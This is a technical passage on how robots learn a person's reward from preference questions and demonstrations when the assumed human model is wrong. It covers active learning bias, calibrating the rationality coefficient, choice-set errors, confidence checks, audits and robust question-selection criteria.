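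Sloman and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smaller misfit, since the largest divergence fell from 4.44 to 1.85. However, assuming ten times the true noise is itself an error. By the standard formula for two normal distributions, it adds about 1.81 to the divergence in every experiment, including those where the straight line fitted well. A more direct explanation is that missing a value by a distance d adds d²/2σ² to the loss, so with ten times the assumed noise each miss adds a hundredth as much. The learner still fits a straight line to a curve, but its predictions are so vague that the error adds little to the loss. As Sloman and colleagues point out, the drawback is that the same amount of data supports only weaker conclusions.

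The remedy worked less well with yes-or-no outcomes, which are closer to preference answers. In a version of the experiment where the curve determined the probability of a "yes", adaptive measurement did worse than random measurement at all three levels of assumed noise. More assumed noise reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

### Simulated people choosing between gambles

The preference experiment used 200 randomly generated gambles. Each offered a probability p of winning an amount G and otherwise a loss of L, and the simulated person could accept the gamble or take nothing. The learner assumed a simple version of expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice under risk:

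V = p · G^α − (1 − p) · L^α

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−εV))

V is the gamble's value to the person. The learner had to find α, which sets how quickly the value of money levels off and could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The number ε serves as the rationality coefficient and was 1 for both the learner and the simulated people.

The simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices between gambles better. It changes the value to

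V = w(p) · G^α − w(1 − p) · Λ · L^α

The function w distorts the probabilities, for example by giving unlikely outcomes too much weight, and Λ makes losses count more than gains. Sloman and colleagues drew Λ at random between 1 and 2 and chose each person's parameters so that no value of α in the learner's model could reproduce that person's behaviour.

The learner can miss useful questions, such as whether the person would accept an even chance of winning or losing $10. Under expected utility, this gamble has a value of zero for every α, so the learner always predicts 50% acceptance and the question has no expected information gain. But a person with α = 0.5, moderately distorted probabilities and Λ = 2 would accept the gamble only about 20% of the time, so asking about it would help to expose the wrong model, as question C about the laptop would.

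Sloman and colleagues again ran 1,000 simulations of 100 questions each and measured the loss on answers to all 200 gambles. Adaptive questions reached the best achievable loss sooner than random ones when the simulated people followed expected utility, but led to a consistently higher loss when the people followed prospect theory. People whom the model fitted worse generally produced more bias, though the relationship was looser than in the regression. Setting the learner's ε to 0.1 reduced the bias. With that setting, the learner predicts an acceptance rate of only 55% for a gamble that the person would accept 90% of the time.

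In this experiment the answers do affect which question comes next, so the misfit could have changed both which questions were asked and how much harm an unrepresentative sample of them did. The experiment does not separate these two effects. The learner's model also had only one adjustable number, while the people it was modelling had three. The result shows that adaptive questions can do worse than random ones in preference learning, but the difference could be quite different in size for a richer model.

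Later simulations are consistent with this. Tang and colleagues found in polynomial regression that their selection criteria also did worse than random selection when the criteria gave information much more weight than representativeness. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, where a learner infers what people want from an assistive robot, selection by information gain needed fewer questions than random selection when a few outcomes mattered, but more when the number of outcomes was highest. Selection by information gain also did worse than random selection on the easiest comparisons, where one option was far better than the other.

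The same simulations tested two kinds of misspecification under adaptive questioning. Hiding outcomes that the simulated users cared about raised the error sharply, while adding irrelevant ones raised it only modestly. A learner restricted to linear rewards stopped improving before its error fell to 10%, while a more flexible learner kept improving. These errors do not measure active learning bias, because a missing outcome also limits a learner that asks random questions.

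### Starting from incomplete demonstrations

A wrong model can also mislead the robot before it asks its first question. Suppose the owner of the coffee robot demonstrates the task ten times, concentrating on keeping the mug upright and low. The mug passes the laptop at varying distances because the owner isn't thinking about the laptop. If the robot assumes that the owner pays equal attention to every feature, it takes this variation as evidence that the laptop hardly matters. It then starts its questions with a misleading posterior and uses the early ones to correct what it learned from the demonstrations.

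Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, developed a way to detect neglected features. A feature varies more between demonstrations when the demonstrator neglects it than when they control it carefully. Since some features naturally vary more than others, the robot compares the observed variation with simulations in which the feature either did or did not count towards the reward. It takes its starting probabilities from a language model's judgement of which features are relevant. High variation could mean that the demonstrator neglected the feature or that they don't care about it, so the robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

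In *Asking Smarter Questions*, which builds on that method, Merker and colleagues replaced the extra demonstrations with preference questions. They summarise the robot's posterior as a normal distribution over the weights and then correct it in blocks:

| Features | Starting estimate of the weight | Starting certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Well demonstrated | Kept from the demonstrations | Kept from the demonstrations |
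| Relevant but neglected | Zero | None |
| Irrelevant | Zero | Typical of a well-demonstrated feature, scaled down if the language model's votes were divided |

Because the remaining uncertainty is now mostly about the neglected features, information gain selects pairs of motions that differ in those features.

The simulations covered the coffee task and a second task in which the robot carries a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. In each, the demonstrator neglected one or two of the four relevant features. Performance was the true reward of the 20 motions the robot rated highest. The average gain over the standard method was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain in any configuration was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task, when the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

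Correcting only the irrelevant features gave a smaller improvement, so much of the gain came from discarding the misleading evidence about neglected features. Summarising the posterior as a normal distribution without correcting it did worse than the standard method. A version that kept the misleading posterior but scored questions by what they would reveal about the neglected features learned more slowly than the corrected one. When the robot wrongly classed a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and started from a worse estimate.

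These simulations test a different error from the one in the gambling experiment. The demonstrations violated the robot's assumptions, but without hints the simulated person answered questions by exactly the rule the robot assumed. The standard robot therefore started badly, but enough answers could correct its error, whereas the learner in the gambling experiment could never find the right description, however many answers it received.

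Even so, recovery can take more than ten questions. Merker and colleagues also tried the method in a kitchen, learning in simulation and then running the chosen motions on a real arm carrying a knife. When the demonstrations had been given without regard for a cat on the counter, the standard robot still brought the knife much closer to the cat after ten questions than the corrected robot did. So did a robot that asked random questions. When the neglected feature was the direction of the blade, all the methods did about equally well, partly because blade direction varied widely among the available motions, which gave many useful comparisons.

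### When a hint stays too narrow

Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell the person which neglected feature to focus on. In the simulations, hints helped for the first few questions, but when there was only one neglected feature, performance peaked early and then declined. A robot with the standard start and correctly chosen hints levelled off at a lower performance than the same robot without hints.

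The decline occurs because answers given under a hint about the laptop show how much the person cares about the laptop, but not how to weigh it against tilt or height. As these answers accumulate, the estimated weight for the laptop grows. The robot limits the length of its weight vector to one, so the other weights have to shrink, and eventually the robot gives too little importance to features it had learned correctly from the demonstrations. The simulated person followed each hint perfectly, so the model of their attention was correct, and the damage came from asking about the same features for too long. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the hints as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

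The study with 12 people tested both starting distributions, each with and without hints. Each participant answered ten questions in each of two coffee tasks under all four conditions. The corrected start and the hints each improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and using both improved it most. Participants found questions with hints easier to answer and rated the workload at about 17 out of 100, compared with about 25 without hints. When they ranked the conditions, they did not significantly prefer those with hints.

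The study is weaker evidence about learning what people themselves want, because Merker and colleagues told the participants that the robot should keep the mug upright, near the table, and away from the laptop and the person. They needed a known reward to compare the result with. A simulated demonstrator supplied the demonstrations, and the robot was told which feature that demonstrator had neglected, so the study did not test the diagnosis. With one neglected feature per task, hints still improved the result at the tenth question. The study ended there, so it cannot show whether the decline seen in simulation would have followed.

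### How much damage a small error can do

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this for a learner that watches demonstrations and picks the reward that makes them most probable.

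The discouraging theorem applies to any task with continuous actions. Whatever model the learner assumes and whatever demonstrations it sees, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model, but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. In the paper's example, actions and rewards are both numbers between 0 and 1, and people with a high reward number prefer high actions. One person has a reward number near 0 but greatly overrates a tiny range of actions next to 1. If the learner sees an action from that range, it infers a reward number near 1. The range can be so narrow that it hardly changes the person's overall behaviour. The proof places such quirks at exactly the actions the learner observes, a coincidence that Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

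Their encouraging theorem puts a limit on the average error:

E‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)]

Here ŵ is the inferred reward, w* is the true one, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters. Halving the divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error. The theorem requires a unique reward that fits the data best. It also requires strong log-concavity, which means that as the reward parameters vary, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least a fixed amount c in every direction. This rules out likelihoods with several peaks or flat stretches. Hong and colleagues give an example of plausible behaviour in a three-by-three grid that violates this condition.

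The bound does not cover adaptively chosen questions, because it averages the model's error over situations that arise from the demonstrator's own behaviour, whereas a learner that selects questions chooses the situations itself. The curvature condition also fails for individual preference questions under the Boltzmann rule. An answer gives information only about the features in which the two options differ, so with two or more weights there is always a direction in which the likelihood is flat and c is zero. A varied set of questions can supply curvature in every direction, but if a learner keeps asking about one feature, the likelihood stays flat for the others. Finally, the theorem assumes that the true reward is among those the learner considers, which is false for the robot with no feature for the laptop.

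Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the bound even for demonstrations. They argue that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward, and that the distance between two lists of weights is a poor measure of how much the resulting behaviour differs. For example, weights of 0.01 and −0.01 on distance from the laptop are close together, but a robot with the first would avoid the laptop and a robot with the second would seek it out. They instead measure the distance between two rewards by comparing how they rank possible behaviours, and conclude that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors.

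Hong and colleagues' experiments were more favourable. They simulated people who misjudged the physics of a task, cared too much about the near future or were still learning. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model came closer to the simulated behaviour. They then collected demonstrations from ten people landing a simulated spacecraft, trained a program to imitate the group, and again found that a better model gave a better estimate of the reward. In each experiment the learner had to infer only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, which avoids the flat directions that arise with several features. Larger errors in the model can be harmful. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found in simulation that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than learning nothing from them.

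### What remains unmeasured

None of these experiments let the learner decide when to stop.

| Study | Source of the error | Who supplied the answers or demonstrations | End of data collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloman and colleagues, gambles | Wrong theory of choice | Simulated people | 100 questions |
| Merker and colleagues, user study | Neglected feature in the demonstrations | 12 people, told what to want | 10 questions per task |
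| *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* | Missing outcomes, or a reward model that was too simple | Simulated people | 1,000 questions |
| Hong and colleagues, spacecraft | Wrong model of the demonstrator | 10 people | Fixed set of demonstrations |

Asking a fixed number of questions can hide part of the harm from a wrong model. The standard coffee robot recovers from its bad start because the experimenter makes it keep asking. A robot that stopped once it expected to learn little more might confidently accept a wrong estimate after two or three answers. The experiments also report average prediction error or the quality of the chosen motions. These measures don't show how confident the learner was in its wrong conclusions. A study of stopping would need to record the learner's confidence and error at the point when it would have stopped asking.

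Evidence from real people is scarce partly because nobody can observe their true reward. Researchers could measure active learning bias without it by asking the same participants adaptive and random questions, training a learner on each set of answers, and testing both learners on further random questions that neither was trained on. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active with random selection at equal budgets for language models. For robots that learn one person's wishes, however, the direct evidence that adaptive questions can do worse than random ones still comes from simulations.

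## Setting the human model and checking it against the answers

Before a robot asks its first question, its designer has already made assumptions about how reliably the person will answer, which answers they may give and which options they have in mind. The corrected starting distribution of Merker and colleagues is another such assumption. Some of these assumptions can later be found wrong, but only by comparing the person's answers with the model's predictions.

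### The risk of assuming too much reliability

Researchers often leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or use one value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this habit in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* and found that setting β too high usually does more harm than setting it too low.

With a higher β, the same answers produce a more concentrated posterior. Suppose two rewards predict opposite answers to a question, and each puts the difference between the options at d. Each answer multiplies the odds in favor of the reward that predicted it by exp(βd). This factor is 9 when βd is 2.2 and about 99 when βd is 4.6. At β = 0, no answer changes the posterior. When β is very large, a single answer eliminates every reward that ranks the chosen option below the other.

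Mistakes make this worse. Ghosal and colleagues show that when a person passes over a better option, the probability of their choice under the true reward obeys

P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−β · gap)

where the gap is the reward that the mistake costs. The likelihood of the true reward therefore falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A correct answer gives no comparable boost, because no probability can exceed 1.

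Suppose the owner of the coffee robot chooses ten times between an upright mug and a tilted one, and picks the upright one nine times. One candidate reward gives the upright mug one unit more than the tilted one. Another ignores tilt, so it predicts that the owner will pick the upright mug 50% of the time. The table shows how the odds between these two rewards depend on the assumed β.

| Assumed β | Predicted share of upright picks if tilt matters | Odds that tilt matters |
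|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 4 to 1 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 12 to 1 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 40 to 1 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 9 to 1 |
| 6.9 | 99.9% | 1 to 1 |
| 9.2 | 99.99% | 1 to 10 |

At the highest setting, the model gives the single tilted pick a 1-in-10,000 chance. This outweighs the nine picks that fit, so the robot concludes that the owner doesn't care about tilt. Setting β too low weakens the right conclusion but doesn't reverse it. Assuming extra noise also reduced active learning bias in experiments by Sloman and colleagues, and the tempered posteriors in the next section similarly reduce the weight of each answer.

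Ghosal and colleagues also argue that if the person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones at any β. Their proof doesn't establish this, because a reward that exaggerates the gap between two options fits a correct choice better than the true reward does. The true reward does always give a correct choice between two options a probability of at least 50%, but this is a weaker claim.

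### Calibrating with known rewards

To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues give the person a reward to follow. This leaves β as the only unknown in the formula, and they choose the value that makes the person's responses most probable.

They tested this on a grid of 100 squares in four colours, where the reward assigns a number to each colour. The learner first fitted β to five responses for each of four known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more responses. The researchers measured regret on a scale where 0 means the robot does as well as if it knew the reward and 1 means it does no better than acting at random. When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule, the fitted β was off by about 0.05 on average, and the learner did about as well as one that knew the true value. A learner that assumed β = 1 did much worse with very noisy people and about as well with more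 reliable ones. Underestimating β increased the error in the inferred reward numbers but barely worsened the robot's behaviour.

Real people also make systematic errors, which no value of β describes exactly. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who judged an experience by its most intense moment, or who were too optimistic about what would happen next. Fitting β helped with the first two biases. When a simulated demonstrator had both, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 for a learner with a perfect model of the person.

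Fitting β didn't help with optimism. The best value varied a good deal from one reward to another, so a value calibrated on known rewards didn't carry over to the unknown one. With strong optimism, all the candidate rewards also fitted the behaviour about equally badly, so the learner couldn't identify the true one. With extreme short-sightedness, the Boltzmann rule fitted the behaviour well, but it did so under many different rewards, so even a good fit didn't show the learner which was right.

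These optimistic people were giving demonstrations, which require a person to predict where each move will lead. Someone who compares two finished motions has nothing to predict, so optimism should matter less for preference questions. Short-sightedness can still affect comparisons, for example if the owner judges a video mainly by its opening seconds. In simulations of such comparisons, fitting β substantially improved the inferred reward, but only over a narrower range of short-sightedness.

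Seven people then took part in a study on the same kind of grid. For each of five rewards, they gave five demonstrations and answered five comparisons. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and used that fit to infer the fifth. They made demonstrating hard on purpose by running the game at six steps a second and having the marker keep sliding if the participant pressed no key. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback.

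The near-perfect comparisons are weak evidence of how reliably people report their own wishes. The screen displayed the reward for each colour and the number of steps each path spent on it, so participants could work out the answer by arithmetic. An owner comparing two ways of carrying coffee has no such numbers. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that asking people to adopt a known reward may be difficult in some settings.

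A learner can also estimate β during the real questions by averaging over the remaining candidate rewards. It then has to hold the length of the weight vector fixed, because doubling every weight and halving β gives the same predictions.

Several recent methods don't use a single β for everybody. In work on language models, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β from answer to answer according to how reliable the feedback should be. *PEBS* (2026) calibrates each rater separately, because a model fitted to pooled ratings describes an average rater who may resemble none of the real ones. *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from comparisons of emotions, estimates each annotator's reliability, starting from an assumed value of around 0.83 so that a few odd answers don't count for too much. According to the paper, this reliability is an estimate within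 the model and not a measured accuracy, so someone with unusual but steady views could look unreliable.

### How the coefficient changes what the robot asks

Ghosal and colleagues separated the effect of β on selecting questions from its effect on interpreting answers by giving the learner the correct β for both uses, for neither, or for only one. The learner could ask for demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops, in which the person halts the robot partway through a motion.

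| Assumed β for everything | True β for demonstrations | True β for comparisons | True β for stops | Use in which the correct β mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | Selecting what to ask for |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Reading the responses |

In the first row, the simulated people were very good at comparisons and very bad at demonstrations. A learner that assumed β = 1 for both underestimated how reliable the comparisons were and asked for the wrong kind of feedback. Underestimating reliability is safer when interpreting answers, but it can hurt the choice of what to ask for when it hides which source is best. In the second row, the learner still asked mostly for demonstrations, the most reliable source, despite the wrong β, and the damage came from trusting them too much. In a further test, every source was again less reliable than assumed, but comparisons were the best,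 and β mattered both for choosing what to ask for and for interpreting the answers.

Even when β is the same for every kind of feedback, its value affects which kind is most informative. At high values, demonstrations gave the most information, because the person chooses from a huge number of possible motions. At low values, comparisons gave more, because an erratic demonstrator often produces a motion that reveals little, whereas a comparison can limit the choice to two motions whose difference is informative.

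The same problem can arise among preference questions alone. In the earlier two-camera example, the owner picked the more upright carry 95% of the time from the side view and 65% of the time from above. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely and disagree about which carry is better. A robot that assumes 80% for both views expects 0.278 bits from either question. With the correct percentages, it would expect 0.714 bits from the side view and 0.066 from the overhead view. The robot would therefore ask both equally often, although the side view provides more than ten times as much information. Lowering β for all questions wouldn't correct this, but using a separate β for each camera would.

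### Answers and options that the model leaves out

The "About Equal" answer that Bıyık and colleagues added to the choice model saves a person who sees no difference from having to guess. A standard way of modelling it adds one number, δ, the margin by which an option has to lead before the person is likely to choose it:

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − β[R(A) − R(B)]))

The probability of picking B has the same form with the options swapped, and "about equal" gets the remaining probability. With δ = 1, the model predicts "about equal" 46% of the time for two equally good motions. If β times the difference in reward is 2.2, it predicts A 77% of the time, B 4% and "about equal" 19%. The robot can learn from an "about equal" answer that the difference is small, which it cannot learn from a single forced choice.

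Offering "about equal" as an answer can also expose a missing feature. In the laptop example, the two paths in question C were equally fast and equally smooth, so a model with δ = 1 would predict "about equal" nearly half the time. An owner who cares about the laptop will usually choose the path farther from it. Under the model, ten definite choices in a row would have a probability of about 0.002. Even with the extra answer, C has no expected information gain.

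In a user study for *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), participants found choices with an "About Equal" option slightly but consistently easier than marking the strength of their preference on a scale. The quality of the learned rewards did not differ significantly between the two formats.

A model can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

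The denominator of the Boltzmann rule sums over the options the person could have chosen, so a wrong list of options can lead the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose a robot sends its owner three videos of paths that carry a mug past a laptop at distances of 20, 30 and 40 centimetres. The owner's tablet fails to refresh and shows the 20-centimetre path next to an older one at 10 centimetres. The owner picks the 20-centimetre path, the safer of the two, but it is the closest of the three on the robot's list. If each 10 centimetres is worth one unit of reward and β is 1, the robot calculates that someone who wants the mug far from the laptop would pick that path with probability 0.09, and someone who wants it near would pick it with probability 0.67. The choice therefore shifts the robot's odds by a factor of about 7 towards the wrong reward.

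Freedman and colleagues measured how much such errors matter in four simulated grids, where a robot learned from a demonstration how much to avoid lava. They drew the person's list of possible demonstrations and the robot's version of it at random. Regret here is the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the correct list, so a negative value means the error helped.

| Robot's list | Could the person choose the best option on either list? | Mean regret |
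|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some options missing, others wrongly included | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.228 |
| Some options missing, others wrongly included | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the highest being 24.7. These occur when the person picks the best of several poor options and that option happens to be the worst on the robot's list, as with the tablet.

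In a more realistic test, people considered only routes ending at the goal, but the robot assumed they had also considered staying away from it. This one mistake led to a regret of 0.666, even though it made the robot underconfident.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming a long list of options, which makes the worst case less likely. But in the peanut example, the robot made its mistake because its list was already too long. Preference questions allow a more direct remedy because the robot supplies the options. It can record what the screen displayed, check that the person watched each video to the end, and offer "I couldn't see the difference" as an answer. If the person makes a choice that isn't on the robot's list, the list is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues advise having the robot fall back on a safe default behaviour.

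### When no hypothesis explains the person

Calibration can't anticipate everything, so a robot also needs a way to notice during use that its model is failing. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot infer β, which they call its situational confidence, along with the reward. If one of the candidate rewards explains what the person did, the robot infers a high β for that reward. If the person's behaviour looks haphazard under every candidate, the most probable β is low for all of them. The robot flags a problem when the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every reward. They suggest using a few simulated examples to set the threshold.

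The posterior alone can't show whether any candidate fits the answers, because it only compares the candidates with one another. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) show this in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, using a simulated robot arm that helps a person steer it. The robot knew two goals, and the arm moved towards a third. The posterior probability of one known goal quickly rose to 1 because the path came closer to it than to the other, but the confidence in both goals stayed low throughout.

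The same method can work for preference answers if the questions are varied enough. After the 30 random questions about the laptop, the robot's odds for smoothness were 657 to 1 at the original β. If it instead fits a separate β to each hypothesis, the odds fall to about 1.4 to 1. The best β for smoothness is about a fifth of the original, and the best β for speed is zero, meaning that under that hypothesis the answers look random. But if the robot has asked only question A, the fitted β for smoothness stays at its original value, because the hypothesis already predicts the observed 90% share of smooth picks.

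Bobu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people who guided a real robot arm carrying a cup. The robot's features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When participants tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right reward. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own body, a distance the robot had no feature for, the robot had low confidence in every reward.

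The method failed in some other tests. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently learned that the laptop mattered. The method also gave false alarms. The robot scored the distance to the table at every moment, so the ideal motion by its measure dropped to table height at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot therefore rated a single gradual demonstration as poor even though the robot had the right feature, and it needed several demonstrations to identify the reward.

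For physical corrections, the robot judged each push by its effort, as described earlier. In the offline data that Bobu and colleagues collected from 12 people, confidence was significantly higher when people corrected a feature the robot knew. Another 12 people then corrected a robot as it learned, with either a fixed β or an inferred one. When they corrected something outside the robot's list of features, inferring β significantly reduced regret, and participants noticed less unintended learning. The two methods did about equally well when participants corrected a known feature. The researchers showed participants the desired motion beforehand so that everyone was teaching the same thing.

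Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that when confidence is low, their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a failure of the Boltzmann rule itself. They also warn that a flexible set of rewards will nearly always contain one that explains a single input. Only a large and diverse collection of inputs can rule out all the wrong rewards.

### What the robot should do with low confidence

The simplest response is to learn less from the person's behaviour. At β = 0 every reward gives that behaviour the same probability, so the posterior doesn't change, and at intermediate values it changes less than it would at a high β. A robot helping with a task could also discard the input and continue. This prevents false conclusions, but the robot still doesn't know what the person wants.

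Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person should stop and ask for clarification. Zurek and colleagues' robot asks for demonstrations of whatever it is missing, learns a new goal or skill from them and adds it to its list. In their tests with an expert user, it learned an unknown destination and how to pour from a cup. When the user attempted the same thing again, the robot's confidence rose and it began to help.

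Until then, the robot hands back control. Zurek and colleagues set the person's share of control to 1/β for the most likely goal, with a maximum of 1, so the person steers alone whenever the inferred β is 1 or less. A comparison method that based its help on the distance to the predicted goal pulled the arm towards a known goal that merely lay near the route, and the user had to fight it. In a user study with non-experts, Zurek and colleagues' method again outperformed earlier ones when the person wanted something unknown to the robot.

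A robot that learns from preference questions can hand back control in a similar way. If its predictions fail when the laptop is close to the path, it can let the owner choose the route in those situations and act on its own in all others.

### Auditing the model with random questions

A more direct check is to predict the person's answers and count the mistakes. The robot draws audit questions at random from the situations where it will be used, and records its prediction before the person answers. It can train on these answers afterwards, but they only count as a test if the model hasn't yet learned from them.

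Suppose the model gives one of the two answers a probability of 90% on each of 20 audit questions. It should get about 18 right. It gets 12 right. If the model were correct, the probability of a result at least this bad would be

P(12 or fewer right) = Σₖ C(20, k) · 0.9ᵏ · 0.1²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0004

with k running from 0 to 12. The designer can be fairly sure that something is wrong.

With 20 questions, a robot can reliably detect only large errors in its model. If it raises an alarm at 15 or fewer correct predictions, it gives a false alarm about 4% of the time. This rule has about a 95% chance of detecting a model that is right 60% of the time, but only a 37% chance if the model is right 80% of the time. With 100 questions and an alarm at 84 or fewer, the false alarm rate is still 4%, but the chance of detecting the 80% model rises to 87%. The robot can also miss rare situations. If the laptop is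 on the wrong side of the desk in one situation out of 20, there is a 36% chance that 20 random questions will never include it.

The formula also assumes that the mistakes are independent. While the posterior is still spread over several rewards, one wrong guess about the reward can make many predictions wrong at once. A safer method is to draw a reward from the posterior, simulate all 20 answers with it, and repeat this thousands of times, counting how often the simulated score is as low as the real one. This also works when the predicted probabilities differ between questions. Testing after every answer increases the risk of a false alarm, so the designer should fix the number of audit questions in advance. A later section uses the test result as a condition for stopping.

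Answers to selected questions are a weaker check. Information gain favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict, and a single answer can hardly contradict a prediction of 50%. If the model gave 50% on all 20 questions, 12 correct predictions would be an ordinary result. Selected questions can still show that the person is less reliable than assumed. For example, if the owner's answers to question A split evenly between the smooth and the fast path, neither hypothesis fits. But if the robot asks only A, it can't detect the effect of the laptop.

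### Noise or a missing feature

An audit can fail for at least two reasons. The owner may answer more erratically than the model assumes, or may consistently follow something the model leaves out. Lowering β makes the predictions more cautious in either case. But if the model leaves out the owner's concern for the laptop, the robot will then treat an owner who is 90% consistent as nearly random, and it will still carry the coffee past the laptop.

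Errors from noise should be scattered over the questions, apart from being more common when the options are close. Errors from a missing feature line up with some property of the options. The designer can therefore sort the eight wrong predictions from the audit by properties that the robot records but doesn't use in its reward. Suppose the laptop's position gives this result:

| The path that the model expected the owner to pick | Questions | Wrong predictions |
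|---|---|---|
| Runs nearer the laptop than the other path | 10 | 7 |
| Runs farther from the laptop than the other path | 10 | 1 |

If the eight errors had fallen at random, the chance of seven or more landing in the first row would be about 1%. That is suggestive, but a designer who tries 20 unrelated properties has about an 18% chance of finding at least one split like it, so the suspicion needs a fresh test. Question C provides one because its two paths differ only in their distance from the laptop. Under the model, the chance that the owner picks the farther path in nine or more of ten such questions is also about 1%. The designer has to add these questions by hand.

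Repeating some questions also helps. If the owner answers every question at random, with a 60% chance of picking the expected path, two answers to the same question will agree only 52% of the time. If the owner follows the distance to the laptop and errs 10% of the time, they will agree 82% of the time. The repeats should come long enough after the originals that the owner doesn't answer from memory.

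Different patterns call for different repairs:

| Pattern in the errors | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered, and repeated answers often differ | More noise than assumed | Lower β |
| Concentrated in one camera view | Some videos are harder to judge | A separate β for each view |
| More common when the expected option is on the left | A habit of choosing the option on the right | Randomise the positions and model the habit |
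| More common when the expected path is near the laptop, and repeated answers agree | A missing feature | Add the distance to the laptop and ask about it |

The search works only for properties the robot has recorded. If the owner dislikes the arm's noise and the robot has no microphone, the errors may look scattered even though repeated answers agree. The designer can then ask the owner what they were paying attention to.

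## Question criteria that allow for a wrong likelihood

Calibration and audits reduce the error in a human model but seldom remove it, and a robot has to choose its first questions before it has any answers to check. Another option is to keep the model and change the score that ranks the questions. The human model supplies the likelihood, which is the probability of the person's answer under each candidate reward. Ordinary information gain assumes this likelihood is correct, so a mistake in the model can make a question score well.

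Three recent proposals replace the ordinary score with a more cautious one. They concern scientific experiments in general and do not focus on human preference queries, although two include a simulated preference task.

Two questions show how the scores differ. A robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want smooth motion or speed.

- **Question S** offers a smooth path and a fast one. The human model predicts that an owner who wants smoothness picks the smooth path with probability 0.82, and an owner who wants speed with probability 0.18.
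- **Question Z** offers two equally smooth paths, one of them extremely slow. An owner who wants smoothness has no preference and picks the slow path with probability 0.5. An owner who wants speed picks it with probability 0.

Ordinary information gain slightly prefers S, at 0.320 bits against 0.311.

### Guarding against wrong starting odds

*Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac, 2022) scores each question by its worst case over a set of starting distributions. This ambiguity set contains every distribution over rewards whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the robot's own is at most ε. The method treats the likelihood as certain, so it covers only part of the problem. It still has some bearing on a wrong likelihood, which may have distorted the posterior from earlier questions that serves as the starting distribution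 for the next one.

Finding the exact worst case is hard, because the information gain can have several local minima within the set. Go and Isaac simplify the problem by writing the gain as an average over rewards:

gain(Q) = Σ_w P(w) d(w), where d(w) = KL(P(q | Q, w) ‖ P(q | Q))

Here d(w) measures how far the answer probabilities under reward w lie from the robot's overall prediction. If the overall prediction stays fixed while the weights P(w) vary, the worst case has a convenient form:

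robust gain(Q) = max over λ > 0 of [−λε − λ log Σ_w P(w) exp(−d(w)/λ)]

The simplification overstates the true worst case by at most ε. To use the formula, the robot computes d(w) for each reward in its posterior sample, as it could for ordinary information gain, and then searches for the best value of a single number, λ. The search adds little computation. The result is close to the ordinary average of the d(w) when ε is small and approaches the smallest d(w) when ε is large.

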